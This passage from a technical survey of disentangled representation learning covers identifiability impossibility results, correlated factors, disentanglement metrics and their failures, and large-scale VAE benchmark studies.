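The proof requires a rotation or reflection that mixes every pair of dimensions, so its matrix A must contain no zeros. Locatello and colleagues use A = I − 2vvᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and v is a vector of length 1. They set the first entry of v to √α, for some α between 0 and 0.5, and make the remaining entries equal. For two factors and α = 0.1, the rows of A are (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.6, −0.8). By the chain rule, ∂f_i/∂z_j is A_ij multiplied by the slopes of the one-variable conversions in the other steps. A_ij is non-zero and the slopes are non-zero almost everywhere, so the derivative is also non-zero almost everywhere. Each α gives a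 different f, so there are infinitely many such functions.

### The earlier result of Hyvärinen and Pajunen

Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) showed in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that nonlinear ICA always has infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. Their construction, restated in *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019), builds independent components from the observed data one at a time.

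Body height and foot length can serve as the observed data. The first component is a person's height percentile. The second is the percentile of that person's foot length among people of exactly the same height. Whatever the height, this second number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it is independent of the first. If the components y₁, …, y_m already exist, a further measurement X with the value x adds the component

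y_{m+1} = P(X ≤ x | y₁, …, y_m).

Starting instead with foot length, or with almost any smooth combination of height and foot length, such as their sum, gives a different pair of independent components. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the two-variable version of this construction to Darmois in 1952 and conclude that any such combination could be considered an independent component. Assuming non-Gaussian sources makes linear ICA work but doesn't help here, because a further conversion can give each component whatever distribution the assumption requires.

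Hyvärinen and colleagues describe the 2019 theorem by Locatello and colleagues as a slight variation on Darmois's construction. Darmois's construction starts from the observed data and doesn't specify how thoroughly each solution mixes the true factors. Locatello and colleagues start from the factors themselves, and they say their main novelty is an explicit alternative code in which every dimension depends on every factor. They also state the result in terms of the generative models that disentangling methods use.

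### What follows from the theorem, and what does not

Two worlds with different factors can produce the same pictures equally often. In one, the factors are z and a decoder turns them into pictures. In the other, the factors are f(z) and the decoder first undoes f. A method trained only on pictures cannot distinguish these worlds. If its code separates the factors of the first, it mixes those of the second, so it must fail in at least one. More data would not help, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

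So no method that uses only the data can succeed for every generating process. A method could still succeed on the data people actually have, which may come overwhelmingly from worlds of the first kind. Locatello and colleagues write that their result "does not necessarily mean it is an impossible endeavour in practice", since real processes may have structure that a suitable inductive bias can exploit. The bias must lead the method to particular solutions, and those solutions must match the way the data arose.

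A preference for simple functions is an obvious way to choose among the representations that independence allows. It would rule out nearly all the 16! codes for four bits, because most of them amount to arbitrary lookup tables. It would be less effective at ruling out (b₁, b₁ XOR b₂), which takes one operation to compute. It probably wouldn't rule out rotated Gaussian positions at all, since the first layer of a decoder can usually undo a rotation without making the decoder more complex.

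Other researchers have replied that existing networks already have a useful bias. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, accept the theorem but hold that common autoencoders disentangle effectively in practice. One possible reason is that a VAE's encoder adds separate noise to each latent dimension, which can make some rotations of the code better than others even when the prior is unchanged by rotation. Locatello and colleagues tested more than 12,000 models and did not find this kind of bias reliable. Hyvärinen and colleagues instead drop the impossibility constructions' assumption that each data point is a separate random draw, for example by using the order of observations in time.

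### When the true factors are correlated

In the examples so far, the true factors were independent. In ordinary data they often aren't, and a penalty on dependence can then favour the wrong code.

Suppose height and foot length, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, have a joint Gaussian distribution with a correlation of 0.8. A code with one dimension for each has a total correlation of 0.51 nats, as calculated in the first section. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated and, because the variables are jointly Gaussian, also independent, so a code made of those two has a total correlation of zero. With γ = 40, FactorVAE's best setting on dSprites, the penalty would be about 20 nats for the correct code and zero for the mixed code (ignoring the noise that the encoder adds), and a higher γ would widen this gap.

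An ordinary VAE has the same problem in a milder form. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* that if the prior is factorial and the true factors are dependent, a model can match the data distribution perfectly only with an entangled code. Their proof requires a smooth, invertible map that turns the factors' distribution into the prior. A disentangled code can only reorder the factors or stretch each one separately, which leaves them dependent, so it can't match a prior with independent dimensions. If the pictures show the factors exactly, a model with a disentangled code falls short of the best average log-probability by at least the factors' total correlation, which is 0.51 nats for height and foot length. Under Theorem 1, the correct code is one of many equally good solutions, but here it fits the data worse than the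 best entangled codes.

Träuble and colleagues then tested how much this matters. They sampled training pictures so that two factors, c₁ and c₂, tended to rise together. With both factors on the same scale, the sampling probability was proportional to exp(−(c₁ − c₂)²/(2σ²)), so a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. For each dataset and value of σ, they trained 180 models, using six kinds of VAE (including β-VAE and FactorVAE), six settings for each kind, and five random seeds for each setting. The whole study had 4,260 models. Their entanglement score measures how strongly two factors share latent dimensions, so lower is better.

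| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Other pairs (median at σ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes: object size and orientation | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation and x-position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The effect is large on 3D Shapes and small on the other two datasets, where the models separated the factors less well even without correlation. On 3D Shapes, the model with the best DCI score at σ = 0.2 had learned roughly the sum and difference of size and orientation. One dimension changed both together, along the line of the correlation, and another changed them in opposite directions.

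Standard disentanglement scores showed no clear trend as the correlation between two factors grew, partly because they average over all the factors, so a single entangled pair barely changes the average. When Träuble and colleagues computed the scores for the correlated pair alone, only DCI detected the entanglement.

The entangled codes still contained the information about size and orientation. The same model could reconstruct combinations of the two that had essentially no chance of appearing in training, and it placed them sensibly among its existing codes. A simple linear regression from the two entangled dimensions to the two factors, fitted with labels for 100 pictures, cut the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17. This correction failed in some other settings, such as those involving colour, which has no natural order. Training on pairs of pictures that differ in one factor worked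 better and often gave perfect DCI scores, but such pairs must be available.

The sum and difference are arguably a reasonable description of correlated data. "Body size" and "relative foot length" are easy to understand, and they summarise a population of people efficiently. But Träuble and colleagues point out that the correlation may not hold elsewhere. A code learned from one age group might be applied to another, or a user might want to change one factor alone. A code that mixes a protected characteristic with a property used to make decisions also raises a fairness concern. Whether these are good reasons to want the original factors depends on what the code is for.

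Labels do not remove the conflict if the method still requires independence. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) tests methods that are trained on labels for the true attributes and assign each attribute its own part of the code. Correlated attributes cannot be encoded in fully independent parts, so minimizing the mutual information between the parts worsened performance. The paper recommends conditional independence instead, which allows dependence between the parts that the attributes explain.

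### Requiring only that all combinations be possible

Roth and colleagues propose a weaker condition that needs no labels. It requires only that every value of one factor can occur with every value of another. In their example, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, so animal and background are strongly dependent, but a cow on sand is still possible. Formally, the support of a distribution is the set of values with a probability or density above zero, and it is factorized if it contains every combination of the values that the separate dimensions can take. Independent variables always have a factorized support, but dependent variables can have one too.

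Suppose a heart appears only at the corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square, and much more often at (0, 0) and (1, 1) than at the other two. Its x- and y-positions are correlated, but all four combinations occur, so the code (x, y) passes. The code (x + y, x − y) takes the values (0, 0), (1, −1), (1, 1) and (2, 0). Its first dimension can be 0, 1 or 2 and its second −1, 0 or 1. This code fails because five of the nine possible combinations never occur.

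Roth and colleagues use the Hausdorff distance to turn the condition into a training penalty. Here, the Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any combination of the dimensions' separate values to the nearest code that actually occurs. It is 0 for (x, y) in the example and 1 for the sum and difference. Checking every combination of ten dimensions would take far too long, so their method, Hausdorff factorized support (HFS), adds up the distances for pairs of dimensions within each batch. A reconstruction term stops the encoder from giving every picture the same code, which would make the penalty zero. HFS can replace the KL term of a VAE or be added to it.

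The table gives median DCI disentanglement scores on 3D Shapes, in percent. Except in the first column, the models were trained on images with correlated factors. All were tested on images with uncorrelated factors. In the training images for the last column, one factor was correlated with all the others.

| Method | No correlation | One pair | Two pairs | Three pairs | One factor with all others |
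|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 70.7 | 71.6 | 55.6 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| FactorVAE | 66.1 | 70.8 | 57.2 | 46.8 | 31.6 |
| HFS alone | 78.3 | 77.8 | 56.0 | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| β-VAE with HFS | 91.2 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 47.9 | 63.5 |

HFS improved β-VAE in every column. One of the largest gains came when the factors were uncorrelated and assuming independence was correct, so HFS must do more than tolerate correlated factors. It may give the encoder a better training signal. The scores still fell as correlations were added, and the way Roth and colleagues set up the test may be part of the reason. They used σ = 0.1 for the correlated pairs, which makes the lowest value of one factor e⁻⁵⁰ times as likely to occur with the other's highest value as with its lowest. No training set would contain the lowest value paired with the highest, so even the true factors would fail the condition on the training data.

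HFS raised scores on the harder datasets, but they stayed low. With one pair of factors correlated on dSprites, it raised β-VAE's score from 9.5 to 19.7, while a plain β-VAE trained without correlation scored 32.2. On MPI3D, the best HFS models scored 32.8 without correlation, compared with 25.6 for β-VAE. When one factor was correlated with all the others, they scored 16.1, compared with 11.8 for β-VAE.

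A factorized support also can't identify the true factors by itself. The code (b₁, b₁ XOR b₂) uses all four pairs of digits, so it satisfies the condition. The mixed codes of Theorem 1 also satisfy it, because f maps the range of the factors onto itself. If the factors are Gaussian, every combination of values is possible before and after a rotation, so the condition has no effect. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that they still rely on the inductive bias of the encoder and decoder to find the right code among those that satisfy the condition.

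## Metrics and large-scale tests

A code's dimensions can be independent without matching the true factors, so researchers score codes on data whose factors they know. The β-VAE and FactorVAE metrics require new images with one factor held fixed. Most other metrics need only a sample of images labeled with their factor values. They start from a table that relates every factor to every latent dimension and reduce it to one number.

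### Scores from a table of factors and dimensions

These metrics differ both in what fills the table and in the rule that summarizes it.

| Metric | Table entries | Rule | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information gap (MIG) | mutual information | gap between a factor's two highest entries, divided by the factor's entropy | one factor spread over several dimensions |
| Separated attribute predictability (SAP) | how well one dimension alone predicts the factor | gap between a factor's two highest entries | one factor spread over several dimensions |
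| DCI disentanglement | importance of each dimension in predicting the factor | 1 minus the entropy of a dimension's entries | several factors in one dimension |
| DCI completeness | importance of each dimension in predicting the factor | 1 minus the entropy of a factor's entries | one factor spread over several dimensions |
| Modularity | mutual information | 1 minus the squares of a dimension's lesser entries, relative to its highest | several factors in one dimension |

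DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Informativeness measures how accurately the whole code predicts the factors. In the first section's terms, MIG, SAP and DCI completeness measure compactness, while DCI disentanglement and the modularity score measure modularity.

Suppose the data have two factors, size and colour, with equal entropy, and the code has three dimensions. Each entry below is the mutual information between a factor and a dimension, divided by the factor's entropy.

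| Factor | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Colour | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

MIG compares entries within a row. The gap is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 for size and 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 for colour, so MIG is their average, 0.4.

DCI disentanglement compares entries within a column. It normally uses importances from a trained classifier, but applying its rule to the same table shows how the two rules differ. Dimensions 1 and 3 each follow a single factor and score 1. The entries of dimension 2 divide in the proportions 5/6 and 1/6, which have an entropy of 0.65 bits, so this dimension scores 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. The logarithm's base is the number of factors, so the highest possible entropy is 1. The final score weights each dimension by its column total, which gives 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 1, or about 0.80.

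The same table gives a completeness of 0.51 and a modularity of 0.99. Modularity is high because it squares the small entry for colour in dimension 2.

Deleting dimension 2 would raise MIG from 0.4 to 0.7 and DCI disentanglement to 1, even though it could not add information to the code. MIG also does not penalise the serious fault of encoding several factors in one dimension. If one dimension held a two-digit number, with size as the first digit and colour as the second, and the other dimensions held noise, MIG would be 1 and DCI disentanglement would be 0.

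Locatello and colleagues found a real disagreement between two models trained on 3D Shapes.

| Model | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.33 | 0.94 |

The FactorVAE model scores twice as high as the DIP-VAE-I model on MIG but clearly lower on DCI. In latent traversals, the two look about equally disentangled, with DIP-VAE-I slightly better. DIP-VAE-I may have split a factor between two dimensions, which its penalty can encourage. That would lower its MIG but not its DCI disentanglement.

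Metrics usually agree more closely than this. Most ranked the trained models similarly on dSprites and two of its variants, and somewhat similarly on other data, with modularity the main exception. But the rankings also changed with how the table was filled in, even when the rule stayed the same. Locatello and colleagues recommend the DCI rule, ideally with both mutual information and classifier importances. They found that scores were stable with 10,000 labelled examples but much less stable with 100.

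The interventional robustness score measures how little a dimension changes when other factors change. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) omits this score for simulated physical systems. In those systems, changing a cause also changes its effect, so the score would penalize a model for learning the true mechanism.

### The 14,000-model study

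Locatello and colleagues used these metrics to compare six methods: β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and the two versions of DIP-VAE. They trained each method at six strengths of its regularization penalty, with 50 random seeds for each strength, for a total of 1,800 models per dataset and 14,400 overall. The eight datasets were dSprites, three versions of it with random colours or altered backgrounds, Cars3D, SmallNORB, 3D Shapes and MPI3D. They published a first version of the study in 2019, with seven datasets and more than 12,000 models.

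Every model had ten latent dimensions and the same encoder and decoder design, so the scores could differ only because of the method, the strength or the seed. On average, the method explained 37% of the variance in scores within a dataset. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the seed explained the remaining 41%. A run with a poor setting often beat one with a good setting because it had a better seed, and no method was consistently best.

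This is a serious problem for anyone with unlabelled data, who can't compute the scores needed to tell a lucky run from an unlucky one. Locatello and colleagues tested whether settings could at least carry over from labelled data. They picked the method and strength that scored best on one dataset, then compared this choice with a random one using another seed. The table shows how often the informed choice did at least as well.

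| | Same dataset | Another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Another metric | 62.1% | 52.7% |

Ties count as successes here. With 36 combinations of method and strength, two random choices match one time in 36, so choosing at random would already succeed about 51% of the time. A setting chosen on another dataset with another metric is therefore barely better than a random one. Good settings carried over reliably only between dSprites and its coloured version.

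Locatello and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between disentanglement scores and four quantities that need no labels: reconstruction error, the KL term, the lower bound on log p(x) and total correlation.

The study fixed the six strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better at other strengths. It also kept the network design constant, so the 37% doesn't measure how much design matters. Experiments with EncDiff suggest that it can matter a lot, since replacing its diffusion model with an ordinary decoder almost halved its FactorVAE score on 3D Shapes.

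### Independent samples, correlated means

The penalties in most of these methods act on codes sampled from the encoder's distributions, but people normally use the means as the representation. Locatello and colleagues measured the total correlation of both the samples and the means by fitting a Gaussian to 10,000 codes. This method detects only correlation, so a low value doesn't prove independence.

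The methods generally made the sampled codes nearly uncorrelated. For β-VAE and β-TCVAE, a stronger penalty lowered the total correlation of the samples but substantially raised that of the means. The rise was milder for FactorVAE. Only DIP-VAE-I, which directly penalizes correlation between the means, kept their total correlation low on every dataset.

Noise can produce this difference. Suppose the means of two dimensions each have variance 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the encoder adds independent noise with variance 0.9 to each. The sampled values then have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.09. Their total correlation is 0.004 nats, compared with 0.83 nats for the means. The noise keeps the penalty on the sampled values small, but the dependence reappears when the means are used as the representation.

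For many of these models, whether the dimensions are independent depends on which code one examines. A low total correlation during training is not evidence that the code people later use has independent dimensions.

### Do disentangled codes help with later tasks?

A main argument for disentangling is that a program should need fewer labelled examples to learn from a disentangled code. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers to predict the true factors from the codes. They divided the accuracy after 100 examples by the accuracy after 10,000, so a higher ratio meant faster learning.

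Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. Higher scores did go with higher ratios on 3D Shapes for classifiers built from decision trees, when disentanglement was measured with DCI or MIG. On dSprites and its variants, higher scores went with higher accuracy, but this may be because some metrics partly measure how much information the code contains. The ratio is also an imperfect measure, since some AnnealedVAE models had high ratios only because their accuracy stayed poor even with 10,000 examples.

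A disentangled code may help most with tasks other than predicting factors one at a time. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) uses a task that requires comparing factors between pictures. It resembles Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the program chooses from six answers. In every row, one to three factors, such as object colour and wall colour, stay constant. The wrong answers look plausible because they break the pattern in only some of the fixed factors.

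van Steenkiste and colleagues trained 360 VAEs on pictures from 3D Shapes and a modified dSprites, then trained 3,600 reasoning networks on the resulting codes. The more disentangled codes led to faster learning from fewer puzzles. Most of the VAEs reconstructed the pictures well, so the advantage probably came from how the codes arranged the information, and not from how much they contained. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the experiment on 3D Shapes with codes learned from pairs of pictures. It also found a benefit, but only when the reasoning network had seen few puzzles. A network with enough training can apparently learn to separate the factors for itself.

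Results are mostly discouraging for another hope, that a model with separate codes for shape and colour could handle a combination it has never seen. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) cites a series of studies, beginning in 2021, in which Montero and colleagues found that more disentanglement does not necessarily improve generalization to new combinations. It still calls the relationship an open question, partly because those studies covered only some kinds of network. According to *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026), later work by Montero and colleagues shows that even highly disentangled models can fail when the effect of one factor depends on the value of another.

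*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) tested classifiers on combinations of shape and size that were missing from the training data. Accuracy was often no better than guessing, and a linear classifier almost never beat chance. The same models classified new pictures accurately when the test set was chosen at random, so the new combinations caused the failure.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Vector-based Representation is the Key*, report much better results from codes that represent each factor with a vector instead of a single number. They trained models on a random tenth of each dataset and then fitted simple classifiers with 500 labels to predict the factors in the other nine tenths. The table gives results for 3D Shapes. SAE is an autoencoder whose decoder resembles StyleGAN, and VCT is a model that uses attention.

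| Method | DCI, single numbers | DCI, vectors | Accuracy, single numbers | Accuracy, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| SAE | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| VCT | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

The vectors raised accuracy for every method but lowered DCI for three of the four. For β-TCVAE, accuracy doubled while DCI fell by half. Better disentanglement therefore can't explain the improvement. Yang and colleagues attribute it to the larger amount of information a vector can carry. But among runs of the same method, they found that higher disentanglement went with higher classification accuracy, though not with better predictions from linear regression.

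Their test is also much easier than one that leaves out whole combinations of shape and size. Any picture in 3D Shapes has 51 neighbours that differ from it in exactly one factor, and a random tenth of the dataset contains about five of them on average. A model can do well by interpolating between these neighbours, without learning that shape and size can vary separately.

### Choosing a model without labels

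If the seed matters so much, a way to recognize good runs without labels would be almost as valuable as a better method. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, propose comparing the runs with each other. They assume that disentangled models of the same data are all alike, while each entangled model mixes the factors in its own way. Their procedure, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), has four steps:

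1. Train several models with the same setting and different seeds.
2. For each pair of models, measure how strongly every dimension of one is related to every dimension of the other, ignoring order and sign.
3. Give the pair a high score if each informative dimension has one strong partner and no others.
4. Score each model by the median over its pairs.

In step 3, the score for a dimension is its strongest relation squared, divided by the sum of all its relations. If one model has learned (x, y) and a second has learned (−y, x), each dimension is perfectly related to one dimension of the other model and unrelated to the rest, so the pair scores 1. If the second model has instead learned x + y and x − y, every relation is about 0.7, and the pair scores 0.7² / 1.4, or 0.35.

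Duan and colleagues applied UDR to 5,400 models, most of them from the study by Locatello and colleagues. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.54 with those of four metrics that use labels, or 0.60 when the comparison included models across all settings. The average correlation among the labelled metrics themselves was only 0.67. Five comparisons per model worked nearly as well as 45. UDR scores also had a correlation of 0.56 with how quickly a reinforcement-learning program learned a task from the codes.

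In one example, UDR seems to have been more accurate than a labelled metric. A β-TCVAE and a β-VAE had similar FactorVAE scores (0.774 and 0.751), but UDR scored the β-VAE clearly higher (0.607 against 0.444), and its traversals looked better separated. Duan and colleagues also object that labelled metrics assume one correct set of factors. A model that describes colour by red, green and blue would lose points if the labels used hue and saturation, though both descriptions are reasonable.

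But UDR cannot detect a mistake that all the runs share, and neither can the selection method in the InfoGAN-CR paper. If every run learned the sum and difference of x and y, every pair of runs would score 1. UDR cannot find a single good model among bad ones. It often gives higher scores to models that leave out some factors, because a few factors are easier to separate cleanly than many. It also assumes that each factor is continuous and fits in one dimension.

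*A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* proposes a different label-free score, the latent space separation index. It also introduces bfVAE, a model that combines the total correlation penalty with a target for the KL term. The index uses a table of latent dimensions and observed features, such as spreadsheet columns or image pixels. One version of the table records how much each reconstructed feature varies during a latent traversal, averaged over several training runs.

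The index is high if different dimensions affect different features. If two dimensions have effects (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) on four features, the absolute differences between their effects add up to 4. The effects also add up to 4, so the separation is 4/4 = 1. For (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), the differences add up to 2, so the separation is 2/4 = 0.5. Two further terms lower the index if the code neglects many features or relies on only a few dimensions.

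On two simulated tabular datasets, the index agrees only roughly with the β-VAE and FactorVAE metrics, although the paper reports consistent agreement. On the smaller dataset, the β-VAE method had the lowest index of six methods when traversals supplied the effects (0.366), but its FactorVAE score of 0.89 was higher than those of three others. On the larger dataset, five of the six methods scored at least 0.99 on both labelled metrics, so those scores gave little basis for ranking them.

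The index suits data in which each factor has its own features, which is rarely true of pictures. Moving a heart sideways and moving it up change many of the same pixels, so even a perfect code for x- and y-position would score low on separation. bfVAE's low values on real pictures (0.184 on MNIST and 0.116 on CelebA) are therefore hard to interpret.

*Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025), a benchmark for data such as video, replaces the true labels with labels from a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures. The scores changed, but the ranking of methods stayed almost the same. Labelling with a model avoids human labelling, but it works only for properties that the model can recognize.

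### When the metrics mislead

A high score can be wrong even when the true factors are available. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the metrics on artificial codes computed directly from the factors. They knew exactly how each code related to the factors, so any misleading score had to be due to a flaw in the metric.

They concentrated on DCI disentanglement and two measures common in identifiability research. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the highest average absolute correlation that can be reached by pairing each factor with a different dimension of the code. R² is the share of the factors' variance that a regression on the whole code explains. Among 62 papers on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning from 2020 to 2025, they counted 25 that relied mainly on MCC, 9 on R² and 2 on DCI.

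| Artificial code | MCC | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| Linear mixture of highly correlated factors | up to 0.97 | close to 0 |
| Exact copies of only some of the independent factors | 1, even with one factor left | falls as factors disappear |
| Each factor spread over its own 2 to 10 dimensions | falls from about 0.85 to 0.65 | close to 1 |
| Linear mixture with 1.5 to 10 dimensions per factor | too high | rises from about 0.42 to 0.80 |
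| Random noise, half as many dimensions as samples | 0.83 | somewhat too high |

Correlation between factors can raise MCC without any change in how the code mixes them. For example, if two factors x and y have equal variance and the code consists of 2x + y and x + 2y, MCC is 0.89 when the factors are independent and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9. Joshi and colleagues prove that MCC approaches 1 for such mixtures as the correlation approaches 1. A code consisting of the sum and difference is an exception. Its MCC falls from 0.71 to 0.60 under the same change in correlation, because the difference is only weakly correlated with either factor. This exception matters because the model that Träuble and colleagues examined had learned roughly a sum and difference from correlated data.

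The low DCI score for mixed codes is less clearly a fault, because a mixed code should score badly if the goal is one factor per dimension. However, a score near zero doesn't distinguish a code that mixes the factors but keeps all the information about them from one that contains none of it.

R² avoids several of these errors. Correlation between the factors doesn't inflate it, and it stays near zero for random codes. But R² with a linear regression gives code A and code B from the first section the same perfect score, because it measures whether the code contains information about the factors, not whether the dimensions separate that information.

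None of the metrics correctly scores codes when several factors jointly determine another. In an electrical circuit, voltage is current times resistance, so a code with current and resistance loses no information by leaving out voltage. DCI and R² penalized codes that left out such a redundant factor, and MCC didn't penalize missing factors, whether redundant or not.

The high scores for noise come from having too few samples, which lets some of the many dimensions correlate with a factor by chance. Joshi and colleagues advise against trusting MCC when the number of dimensions exceeds a tenth of the number of samples, and recommend always reporting the score of a random code for comparison. Locatello and colleagues used ten dimensions and 10,000 samples, far below this limit. Studies of large language models often exceed it, since a code with 4,096 dimensions would need more than 40,000 samples.

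Joshi and colleagues consider all three measures reliable when the factors are independent and the code has exactly one dimension per factor. They did not test discrete factors or encoders that add noise, so their results do not directly cover the sampled codes of a VAE.

### Benchmark results in 2025 and 2026

The older metrics are still in use. *LatentVerse* (2026), a toolkit for examining codes learned from several kinds of data, reports DCI, MIG, SAP and total correlation. *GDLAM* (2026) applies modularity, MIG and DCI to codes for robot actions. Six of its seven factors describe the movement of the robot's hand, and the seventh describes the gripper. Theoretical work also still relies on MCC. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) uses it alongside the nonlinear Amari distance, which is sensible given how MCC can fail.

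Diffusion and flow-matching models score almost perfectly on 3D Shapes, so the dataset is now too easy to separate the best methods. On MPI3D-toy and Cars3D, the newest of these models still score much lower on DCI than on the FactorVAE metric. DCI better indicates how much room for improvement remains, because the FactorVAE metric is insensitive to moderate rotations of a code's axes. The incomplete labels of Cars3D may explain part of the gap on that dataset.

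## Assumptions about how factors act on the data

Some VAEs give each factor its own dimension. Independence can't explain this, because an independent Gaussian code stays independent when rotated. A randomly rotated code would almost never separate the factors this way, yet the best β-VAE and FactorVAE runs on 3D Shapes reached perfect disentanglement scores. The likely explanation is the way VAEs add noise. This explanation has led researchers to make explicit assumptions about how each factor changes the data.

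### Noise and principal components

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, point out that a VAE's encoder adds noise to each latent dimension separately. If it could also add correlated noise, rotating the code and the noise together would leave the training objective unchanged. Because the noise is separate, a rotation can change how much it harms the reconstruction.

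Suppose x and y each have variance 1 and the decoder turns them into the data point (3x, y). When the noise is small, the KL term depends on the noise almost entirely through the product of its two variances, so let that product be v². The noise adds an average squared error of 9σ_x² + σ_y². This is lowest when the two terms are equal, with σ_x² = v/3 and σ_y² = 3v, for a total of 6v. Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes both dimensions affect the data equally, which raises the minimum error to 10v.

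| Data point | Code | Squared effect of each dimension | Lowest error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3x, y) | x and y | 9 and 1 | 6v |
| (3x, y) | rotated by 45 degrees | 5 and 5 | 10v |
| (2x, 2y) | x and y | 4 and 4 | 8v |
| (2x, 2y) | rotated by 45 degrees | 4 and 4 | 8v |

Each column of the decoder's Jacobian is the effect of one dimension of the code, and the lowest error is 2v times the product of the columns' lengths. Rotating the code doesn't change the area that the columns span. For a given area, the product of the lengths is smallest when the columns are orthogonal (at right angles). The noise therefore favours orthogonal columns, and principal component analysis (PCA) also chooses orthogonal axes.

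When x and y have equal effects, as in the last two rows, every rotation gives the same error, so training does not favor x and y over a rotated pair. Rolínek and colleagues confirmed this with a linear β-VAE trained on points from a flat rectangle in three-dimensional space. When one side was 1.5 times as long as the other, the disentanglement score averaged 0.98. At a ratio of 1.2 it was 0.76, and for a square it was 0.51, with a different rotation in each run. The β-VAE failed on the square because it relies on differences in variance. Linear ICA could have recovered the square's sides, because evenly spread positions are not Gaussian.

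Rolínek and colleagues prove that, for nonlinear decoders, minimizing the error from noise at a fixed KL term makes the columns of the decoder's Jacobian orthogonal at every data point. The proof considers only this part of the objective and assumes that each latent dimension is either nearly free of noise or ignored by the decoder. In their experiments, the KL term was within 3% of the value it would have under this assumption for at least 90% of training.

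When a β-VAE was trained with noise that could be correlated, its score on dSprites fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an ordinary autoencoder. Uncorrelated noise seems to account for most of the β-VAE's advantage in this experiment.

### Removing the advantage with small changes

If this explanation is right, a VAE finds the true factors only when they line up with the directions in which the data vary most locally. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, tested this by altering the pictures while leaving their factors unchanged:

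1. They trained β-VAEs with different seeds and selected the most disentangled and the most entangled model.
2. They trained another network to add a faint pattern to each picture. The pattern made the picture easier to reconstruct from the entangled code and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled one.
3. They trained new models on the altered pictures.

The pattern changed each pixel by at most 0.1 in dSprites and 0.175 in 3D Shapes, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). The control added random noise of the same maximum size. The table gives the average MIG over ten seeds.

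| Method | dSprites: original | altered | noisy | 3D Shapes: original | altered | noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

SlowVAE and PCL (permutation-contrastive learning) both learn from sequences, but only SlowVAE is a VAE. On 3D Shapes, the designed alterations sharply lowered the scores of all four VAEs, while random noise did not. PCL was unaffected, so the images still contained the information needed to separate the factors. The dSprites results are less clear, because random noise lowered FactorVAE's scores more than the designed alterations did.

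Stronger regularization helped the VAEs recover only when it also made them start dropping factors. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real data have the convenient alignment of the original test sets. They designed their patterns to mislead a β-VAE, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary photographs would mislead one.

### Independent mechanism analysis

Researchers can also assume orthogonality explicitly. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* justifies this with the example of voices recorded by several microphones. Each speaker's position determines how strongly their voice reaches each microphone, and nobody has coordinated the speakers' positions. More generally, how one factor affects the data should not be tuned to how another does. Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) expresses this by requiring the columns of the decoder's Jacobian to be orthogonal.

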